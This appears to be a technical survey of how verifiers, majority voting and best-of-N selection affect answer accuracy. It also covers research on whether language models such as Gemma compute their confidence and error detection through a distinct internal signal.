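A verifier can correct a wrong majority vote only if the right answer is among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often it was, using 150 competition maths questions and three open reasoning models. The majority of 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared at least once in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

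In best-of-N, a common selection method, the generator produces N answers, the verifier scores each, and the user takes the highest-scoring one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-N assume an accurate verifier, although unit tests can miss edge cases and maths checkers often recognise only some of the valid answers.

When the scorer is inaccurate, a larger N can make the chosen answer less likely to be right. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are right and score 0.8, 38% are wrong and score 0.3, and the remaining 2% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-4 picks a right answer 90% of the time, best-of-16 72%, and best-of-64 only 27%, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare wrong answers that the scorer overrates.

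Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision at the top of the score range as N grows. That precision may be higher or lower than the average precision of accepted answers. Both cases occur in Iyengar's data, with a score that combines several verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

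### The limits of resampling with real verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue against unlimited resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws". Models wrote solutions to short programming tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The benchmarks' original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Resampling could not close that gap, because it produces more programs that pass the original tests without raising the share of them that are correct.

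Iyengar turned this ceiling into a formula for any number of attempts. For one question, the probability of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), with a = pT and s = pT + (1 − p)F

Here a is the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, whether or not it is correct. Their ratio, a/s, is the precision on that question. The other factor is the probability that at least one of the N answers passes, and only this factor rises with more attempts. For one of the harder questions in the example, the probability of returning a correct answer is 27% after one attempt, 48% after three and 56% after ten, and it can never exceed 56.3%.

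Iyengar tested the formula on public data covering seven benchmarks in maths, science, code and software engineering, with 26 models, 175 agent systems and six kinds of verifier. The method estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample of tasks, then uses the formula to choose how many answers to draw, which models to draw them from and how much checking to do. On tasks outside the sample, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

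Much of the trouble with fixed rules comes from differences in how hard the questions are. On Iyengar's set of 128 maths problems, Llama-3-8B answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. With enough attempts, the model produces at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%.

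A verifier's error rates can also vary between questions. A language model that judged proposed fixes for real software issues was more lenient on easy issues. Using separate error rates for each issue, instead of one pooled pair, cut the error of Iyengar's forecasts from 5.35 to 2.74 points. The formula still assumes that samples for the same question are independent, so near-duplicate answers could make its forecasts inaccurate.

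Error rates also change with the generator. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this FPR was 0.97. Iyengar presents the finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong.

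By Bayes' rule, a stronger model can have a higher FPR and still have better precision. Suppose that GPT-4o writes a correct program 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% of the time, and that the tests pass every correct program. With the FPRs above, 96.7% of GPT-4o's passing programs are correct, compared with 88.1% of Vicuna's. GPT-4o's accepted programs are more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. One plausible reason for the smaller share is that its remaining mistakes are subtle or fall on tasks with poor tests.

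For verifiers that give scores, the effect seems to come from the cut-off. With one fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller. When Iyengar reset the cut-off so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, no more than chance would produce. A user who upgrades the generator should therefore remeasure the verifier's error rates.

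### When no answer is better

A user who rejects an answer and doesn't try again is abstaining. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains that describing a system that can abstain requires both its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. The same paper cites evidence that large models tend to give a wrong answer rather than abstain when the text supplied to them is insufficient. The decision to abstain may therefore have to come from the verifier.

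The original verifier has a coverage of 66% and an error rate of 18.2%. Now take a stricter one that accepts 45% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its error rate is only 6.9%, but its coverage is 29%, and out of 1,000 answers it throws away 330 correct ones. Which verifier is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Count a correct answer as a gain of 1, an accepted wrong answer as a loss of c, and no answer as 0:

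| Policy | Value per 1,000 answers | Best when c is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 600 − 400c | below about 0.2 |
| Original verifier | 540 − 120c | about 0.2 to 2.7 |
| Stricter verifier | 270 − 20c | 2.7 to 13.5 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | above 13.5 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty and there is only one attempt, any verifier that rejects correct answers lowers the share of questions answered correctly. Iyengar found this with a software agent that resolved 32.5% of issues in a single attempt. Filtering its fixes through a language-model judge cut the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Resampling can reverse the loss. In the mix of easier and harder questions, checking a single attempt lowers the share answered correctly from 60% to 54%, but allowing a second attempt raises it to 67.5%.

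Further attempts are not always worthwhile when mistakes are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues applied the same scoring to their programming tasks and found that with a penalty of 4 per mistake, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for making more attempts. With larger penalties, the best number could be zero. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and accepted programs are more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remain.

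The two-group example shows the same pattern. With a penalty of 4 for accepting a wrong answer, the first attempt is worth 0.69 on an easier question (0.81 − 4 × 0.03) and −0.57 on a harder one (0.27 − 4 × 0.21), for an average gain of 0.06. A second attempt is made only when the verifier rejects the first, and about three quarters of those questions are hard, so it loses 0.27 on average. The best policy is therefore to try once and abstain if the verifier rejects the answer. With a penalty of 5, even the first attempt loses on average.

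A stricter cut-off reduces false acceptances, but with a weak verifier it can also reject nearly all the correct answers. Bae tested trained scoring models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time. With cut-offs chosen to let through 1% of wrong answers, they accepted only 2% to 15% of correct ones. On MATH-500, with an average of two attempts per problem, the best scoring model accepted correct answers to 3.5% of the problems and wrong answers to 1.5%, while a perfect verifier would have accepted correct answers to 25.6%. Loosening the cut-off to let through 5% of wrong answers raised the scoring model's figures to 12.6% correct and 7.2% wrong. On GPQA, one scoring model at the looser setting accepted correct answers to 1.0% of the problems and wrong answers to 7.8%. A user would have done better to abstain on every problem unless a correct answer did nearly eight times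 as much good as a wrong one did harm.

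## Whether self-assessment is a distinct computation inside the network

The calculations so far took a verifier's TPR and FPR as given. When a model checks its own answers, those rates depend partly on whether its confidence comes from a separate evaluation or from the same signal that produced the answer. Psychologists have long studied the same question in people, and the experiments on language models use their theory.

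### Three models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how people judge a decision they have just made. Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots, says whether it is drifting left or right, and rates their confidence. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person has a noisy internal reading of d, called X_act, and answers "right" if it is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer was correct, which the person works out from a reading called X_conf. The models differ in how X_conf relates to X_act.

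In the first-order model, X_conf and X_act are the same, so confidence is the strength of the evidence that drove the choice. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have produced that answer.

In the post-decisional model, X_conf = X_act + X_new, where X_new is evidence about the dots that arrives after the decision. If the late evidence outweighs the early evidence, the person realises the answer was wrong.

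In the second-order model, X_act and X_conf are separate noisy readings with a correlation of ρ. The person infers what X_act probably was from X_conf and the answer they have just given, using the same mathematics as for judging somebody else's answer. The answer counts as evidence because it comes from a process that is usually right. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence is about 70% even when X_conf is exactly neutral.

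| Prediction | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| With clearer evidence, confidence rises on correct answers and falls on errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can detect their own errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making the choice affects confidence | No | No | Yes |

All three models predict the pattern in the top row, so finding it does not favour any of them. For the bottom row, Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which people's confidence separated right from wrong answers better when they reported it after deciding than before. The second-order model predicts this, but the other two do so only if new evidence arrives in between.

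A second-order system can still be poor at catching errors. Under Fleming and Daw's equations, someone who is right 84% of the time and whose two readings are equally noisy detects about 57% of their errors if the correlation between the readings (ρ) is 0, 30% if it is 0.6 and 13% if it is 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the model becomes first-order and detects none.

### Tracing stated confidence through Gemma

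Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such signals in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Gemma answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, mostly in a few words and without written reasoning. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, and Gemma wrote its rating next. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

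Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about when the network computes the rating. It might do so at the colon, after reading the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer automatically, store the result at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. The difference is testable because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. At the line break, Gemma has read the question and the answer but not the request. However, the prompt opens by saying that the model gave this answer earlier, which may hint that a review is coming.

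The researchers intervened in five ways.

Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations. To get the pattern for each position, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern should reflect confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

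The patching experiment replaced the input for every answer token with an average, which removed the information about what the answer was. Confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

Noising keeps the answer the same and replaces the activations at one position with an average. Noising at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, and the effect was again largest around layer 25.

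These results might mean only that the line break stores the answer's content, so the researchers moved its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between answers of similar confidence.

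Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones, using a shorter prompt with a rating scale of 0 to 9. When the colon could not draw on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. When the colon could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. When the line break could not draw on the answer, about 20% changed, in layers 22 to 28. This order of layers is consistent with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

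The information also travels by other routes. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the tokens in between carry the information. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Leaving open only the route through the line break reduced this to 40%, so much of the information normally travels another way. The partial recovery under patching also suggests this.

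### How much token probabilities explain

A stored signal could still be a copy of the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting the ratings from six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. The six explained 10.0% of the variance in the ratings. The mean alone explained 8.4%, or 4.9% when the rating came from the same run as the answer. Adding the activations at the line break in layer 40 to the six summaries explained a further 38%.

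Log-probabilities explain about 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, but much of the remaining 90% may not reflect a stable judgement. When Gemma rated the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, the ratings correlated at 0.63, so one set explains only about 40% of the variance in the other. The 10% from log-probabilities is still small compared with that 40%, but less negligible than it is compared with the total variance.

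Log-probability is also only one candidate for a first-order signal. All six summaries use the probabilities of the tokens Gemma wrote and ignore how it spread the rest. They therefore can't distinguish a case where the answer has 40% and a single rival has 35% from one where the answer has 40% and the other 60% is scattered over hundreds of names. Different wordings of the same answer can also split its probability. A fuller description of the original choice might explain more of the ratings.

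Another test avoids this problem because it does not depend on any summary. The activations at the token just before the answer directly determine the answer's first token. If stated confidence were read from the signal that determines the answer, changing those activations should change the stated confidence. Steering, patching and noising at that token had no effect on it. This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, at least for one-token answers. Longer answers involve further choices at later tokens, and steering at the last answer token did change stated confidence.

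Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results support a second-order account, but they don't test the post-decisional model, in which confidence can also differ from the signal behind the choice. One test, suggested by Fleming and Daw's table, is whether the act of choosing affects confidence. Kumaran and colleagues cite other work in which choosing an answer inflated a model's confidence in it, but a simple bias towards earlier choices would produce the same result. The post-decisional model also fits Gemma poorly because its extra evidence comes from the world, and Gemma receives no new information about the world between the answer and the line break. The network only does more computation on the same text with the same weights, which can increase usable information but not mutual information.

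The main pattern also appeared with a numerical rating scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. It was less consistent in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but noising there had no effect, because information about confidence was also available throughout the written reasoning, most strongly at its end. Most leading models now reason at length, so they may not store confidence at a single point as Gemma does in its short answers.

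In multiple-choice tasks the network can compare the options before it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models four options and the choice to abstain. Steering Gemma at the last token before its answer moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. But the steering pattern came from the gap between Gemma's probability for its best option and its probability for abstaining, so steering may partly have acted on the choice to abstain directly, rather than on a separate sense of confidence. The study has stronger evidence of a distinct signal in all four models, where stated confidence helped to predict abstention beyond what token probabilities predicted. That signal was still less accurate than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers.

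### Whether the signal detects errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) tested the prediction in the middle row of the table. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions at temperature zero, 75.5% of them correctly. It then read each answer and classified it as correct or incorrect. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The formula in the previous section gives a precision of about 82%, a verifier gain of 6 percentage points.

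A first-order system can detect some of its own likely errors when a question has more than two possible answers. A trivia question may have hundreds of plausible answers, and the most probable one may have a probability of only 30%, which indicates that it is probably wrong. The paper argues that a first-order system could not detect any errors in this setting because the answer chosen at temperature zero is always the most probable one, but that reasoning holds only for a choice between two options. Rejecting some answers is therefore weak evidence for a second-order signal.

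The better evidence is that token probabilities predicted which wrong answers Gemma rejected no better than chance (AUC 0.48). On the same answers, the confidence Gemma had stated before the check had an AUC of 0.74, and a probe on the line break's activations had an AUC of 0.96. The probe's AUC measures how well the activations predict Gemma's verdict, which was wrong for two thirds of these answers.

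Interventions showed that the signal affects the verdict and is stored in more than one place. After the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the line break's activations in layer 30 recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to separate right from wrong answers. But overwriting those activations in a normal run had no effect in any layer. Overwriting the last answer token severely damaged this ability, and in the middle layers, overwriting both positions did more damage than overwriting the answer token alone. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal. The evaluation probably starts while the network is still processing the answer, which makes it harder to separate judging an answer from producing it.

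The paper also claims that the activations encode whether Gemma can correct a mistake. For 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other outward signals were near chance. The result was stronger in Qwen (0.77) and on a task of classifying how two sentences relate (0.86). An AUC of 0.61 is too low for deciding which of Gemma's trivia corrections to trust.

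### Reading correctness with a probe

Researchers can also train a probe to predict correctness directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several provisional answers along the way. The researchers split the reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer in each chunk and check it against the known solution. They trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer was correct from the activations at the end of its chunk. In many cases a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum, was enough.

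For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's AUC was 0.82 on school maths problems, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The paper reports calibration errors below 0.1, although its table includes a few between 0.13 and 0.14.

Probes transferred unevenly between subjects. A probe trained on MATH problems scored 0.63 on the logic puzzles, close to the 0.67 scored by a probe trained on those puzzles. The logic probe scored higher on three sets of maths problems (0.74 to 0.81) than on its own subject, but its calibration was poor, with errors of 0.17 to 0.31. Some of the signal seems to be common to both subjects, but the relation between its strength and the chance of being right has to be learned separately for each.

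The probe could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy on MATH was 79% at the end of a chunk and about 65% a tenth of the way through. Accuracy is misleading here because always predicting "correct" would score about 77%. Early predictions may also mean that a probe recognises hard questions rather than bad answers. Such a probe would help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to keep.

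Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning once a provisional answer scored high enough. With a cut-off of 0.9, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a cut-off of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping early saved computation but did not make the final answers more accurate.

This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that models "know" when they are right. In Agolli's terms, the activations contain information about correctness, but a probe cannot show that the network uses it. In the Gemma experiments, for example, probes could read confidence one token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect.

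A probe is a separate verifier in that it is trained with labels from outside the generator. These labels are used to fit the probe to the patterns of activations that tend to accompany correct answers, information that the generator alone does not provide. But the probe is also an extension of the generator, because its only evidence about a new answer is the generator's activations, and it cannot supply a fact that they lack. It can therefore reveal more about whether an answer is correct than the generator's own assessment does, as the probes of Orgad and colleagues did, but it will miss a false belief when the activations contain no sign of uncertainty.

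### Whether a check needs a channel other than text

A model's activations can hold information that its text does not. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that someone who sees only the text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications. They propose that providers also release the entropy of each token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

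Their Theorem 1 concerns questions whose right answer depends on facts the model has no access to. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it doesn't exist, the model should decline to answer with at least the same probability. The prompt and weights are identical in both cases, so the output probabilities are too. When ε is below 0.5, the two required probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no model can meet both requirements.

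The proof is correct, but releasing entropy does not help, because entropy is also a function of the prompt and the weights and is therefore identical in both worlds. Mason and Anand accept that the way around this theorem is to give the model outside evidence, such as retrieved documents.

Theorem 2 is about training. A supervisor who lacks the resources to verify a plausible fabrication sees the same text in both worlds and gives it the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to behave differently in them. This result depends almost entirely on assuming a case in which the supervisor has no evidence. Such cases surely exist, but the theorem does not establish how common they are or how informative text is in the others.

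Mason and Anand's own experiment shows that a response's text gives some information about whether it is acceptable. They asked four small models 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to provoke fabrication, such as questions about people who do not exist. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. They then checked a limited number of responses, choosing those that looked most suspicious by either length or entropy. The column for random checks below is calculated by assuming that each check fixes any error it reaches.

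| Share of responses checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy is better than word count for choosing what to check, but word count still beats random selection. With a checking budget of 30%, using word count gives more than half of entropy's improvement over random selection.

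The models' stated confidence was also informative, because it tended to be higher when they were wrong, with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36. Mason and Anand treat this as a failure of the text channel, but reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, close to the 0.76 they report for entropy. A user would need labelled answers to discover that the scores should be reversed. The direction also depends on the questions, since Gemma's stated confidence on TriviaQA tended to be higher when it was right, with an AUC of 0.71.

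Entropy also ranked citations in the wrong order. The models produced invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, so the real ones looked more suspect. Mason and Anand acknowledge that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text, not whether the text is true, which makes it a first-order signal in Fleming and Daw's terms. The activations after a finished answer are a more promising second source of information, but reading them requires access to the network's internals.

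A channel other than text can therefore add information, and the argument for releasing such signals is sound. The stronger claim, that checking is impossible without such a channel, is true only when the text gives no clue and the checker knows nothing about the subject. The Yamamoto question is an example if the training data never mentioned the study. The checker could then learn from the network's internals only that the model lacks the answer, as with Kalai's birthday.

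### A separate evaluation of the same beliefs

In the error-detection paper, Kumaran and colleagues liken answering to recall and evaluating an answer to recognition. People who cannot recall a name can sometimes still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Such a check can fail even though recall and recognition are different processes, because someone who learned the wrong date for a battle will recall that date and then recognise it as correct.

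Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. On a scale where 0 means being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on plausible substitutes and 5.08 on unrelated ones. This is partly because Gemma's own mistakes occur on questions it knows little about, while substitutes can be wrong answers to easy questions. A model's own mistakes are also the wrong answers its weights make most plausible, which makes them harder for an evaluator with the same weights to reject.

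In Fleming and Daw's equations, both readings centre on the truth and only noise causes errors, so the equations leave out systematic errors. Suppose instead that the network learned a falsehood in training, so that both readings centre on the wrong answer, but the evaluator still treats its own reading as centred on the truth. With equal noise and a correlation of 0, the evaluator in the earlier example caught 57% of errors. It now catches about 3%, even though the noise in the two readings is still independent. Catching more errors would require an evaluator that learned something different, or new evidence about the question.

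## What a second pass by the same model adds

A model can evaluate its answer in a separate pass and still hold the false belief that produced it, so only experiments can show how much the second pass helps. Early results seemed to conflict. In 2022, researchers found that models could tell many of their right answers from their wrong ones. A year later, others found that models often made their answers worse when asked to review them.

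### Judging answers and repairing them

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, code and story completion. A model sampled an answer at a temperature of 1 and then judged whether it was true. The researchers scored the answer by the probability the model gave to "True", as Ding later did, and called this score P(True). The largest model's scores separated right from wrong samples, and keeping only answers that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy. Larger models were better at judging their own samples, but this was still harder for the models than other true-or-false tasks because they tended to rate those samples as plausible. Showing a model several of its other samples before it judged one made the scores more accurate.

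In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used the known solutions to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
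| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies reported success. A review that stops at the right answer can never spoil one, and it also tells the model when to try something else. The commonsense questions have five options each, so guessing at random among the remaining options, with two tries at each question GPT-3.5 got wrong, would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly the 89.7% in the table.

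The two papers are compatible because a verdict good enough for ranking answers can be too poor for rewriting them. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of correct answers that a review spoils and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − p) · r > p · h

GPT-4's 95.5% on school maths means about 21 correct answers for every wrong one, so r has to be more than 21 times h. Given 1,000 answers from such a generator, the invented verifier from earlier, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, would reject about 96 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. About 98% of the answers it accepted would be correct, which is useful to someone who can discard the rest. But if the model replaced every rejected answer with a different one, accuracy would fall to 89%, even if it repaired all 32 wrong ones.

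Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the exact place, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 53% of cases. PaLM 2 managed at most 25% on its own solutions. When the researchers told it where the mistake was, it could often correct the solution, with little damage to solutions that were already right.

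Huang and colleagues also showed that gains attributed to a second pass can come from extra instructions or extra samples. In an earlier study of a constrained writing task, reviewing had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With a fuller first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated school maths problems reached 83.0% after nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. To show a benefit, a second pass has to do better than extra samples that use the same amount of computation.

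### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a model's verdicts can improve its answers without any rewriting. Let f(y | x) be the probability that generator f gives answer y to question x, and let u_g(x,y) be the score that verifier g gives that answer. A function w turns the score into a weight. With a simple cut-off, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The reweighted generator is

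f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(u_g(x,y))

where ∝ means that the probabilities for each question are rescaled to add up to one. If J is average accuracy over all questions, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f,g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. For a single question and a cut-off, the gap equals the verifier gain. For a mixed set of questions, the rescaling gives every question equal weight, so the gap matches the result of unlimited resampling. In the earlier example with easier and harder questions, the gap is 16.3 percentage points, while the verifier gain was 21.8.

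Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement still possible. In that example, accuracy rises from 90% to 96.4% on the easier questions, which is 64% of the possible improvement, and from 30% to 56.3% on the harder ones, which is 38%.

They measured both gaps in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question and one verdict on each answer. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from their own verdicts. The relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute for some ways of asking for a verdict, such as written reasoning followed by a score out of ten.

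A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet many models that could improve their maths answers could not improve their Sudoku answers. On 288 4×4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% by itself, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17.0 percentage points, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. The models that improved only in maths had probably seen plenty of checked maths in training but little checked Sudoku.

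By contrast, verdicts barely helped on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and its verdicts added no more than 0.3 points. No Qwen-2 model gained a full point. Song and colleagues suggest that a verdict has little to add because the model either learned the fact or didn't.

That explanation does not hold for all self-checks on facts. Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers gave a verifier gain of about 6 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from how the results were measured. Gemma gave one answer to each question, so its verdicts could help by identifying questions it was likely to get wrong. The generation-verification gap excludes that benefit because it compares only answers to the same question. A model may be able to identify such questions without being able to tell which of its answers to them is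 right.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. Two models of similar ability but with different training data each predicted their own success only somewhat better than the other's. Much of the signal in these predictions therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

The same model can provide different information when asked for a verdict in different ways. With Qwen-2 1.5B, a filter based on the probability of "Correct" gained 5.3 points, one based on a written score out of ten gained 2.8, and requiring an answer to pass both gained 7.7. This is direct evidence against Aksu's remark that verifiers that re-read the same signal are redundant.

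But when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, leaving little for a second pass to add. The share of questions with at least one right answer in a large batch of samples also fell, possibly because the models had rejected rare but correct answers.

### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

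Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether models can verify facts that they cannot produce. They invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. At intervals, they asked each model to give the answer and to judge right and wrong candidate answers. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, a model judged candidates well above chance but almost never gave the right answer itself. Further training on unrelated facts destroyed much of the models' ability to generate the answers, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stayed higher.

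After the models were trained on sentences that updated a fact, they produced only the new answer, but in many cases they accepted both the new and the old. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. A self-check would therefore be poor at catching outdated information. Davidson and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when they tested commercial models on the weekly Billboard song chart. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week.

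They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. At those rates, checking would raise precision from 50% to 87%. Asking for more reasoning did not improve the verdicts overall, but it made OpenAI's models accept more statements, both correct and altered.

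The 87% is probably too high for self-verification, because the wrong scores came from the researchers rather than the model. Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers it was given than wrong answers it had produced, and the same may be true of GPT-5.4. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between checking a user's claim and judging the model's own samples, and they mainly tested the first, so their results don't contradict the near-zero gap on Natural Questions. A model can usefully check a claim from elsewhere even if it can't choose between its own guesses.

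### Self-checks compared with token probabilities

None of these studies shows whether a verdict adds anything to the probabilities the generator has already computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions).

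Instead of having the models write their answers, Phalod calculated the log-likelihood of each option's text (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text) and picked the option with the highest score. One version of the score added up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, and the other averaged them. The two versions can pick different options when the options differ in length. If one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has a single token with a probability of 0.4, the second option has the higher sum and the first has the higher average. When a softmax turns these scores into confidence, the second option gets 62% using the sum, and the first gets 56% using the average.

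For the self-check, Phalod gave the model the answer selected by the averaged score and measured how strongly the model favoured "True" over "False" as the next token. The table shows each signal's AUC for separating right from wrong answers, using the default wording of the check.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy (averaged score) | Averaged log-likelihood | Self-check | Summed log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
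| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
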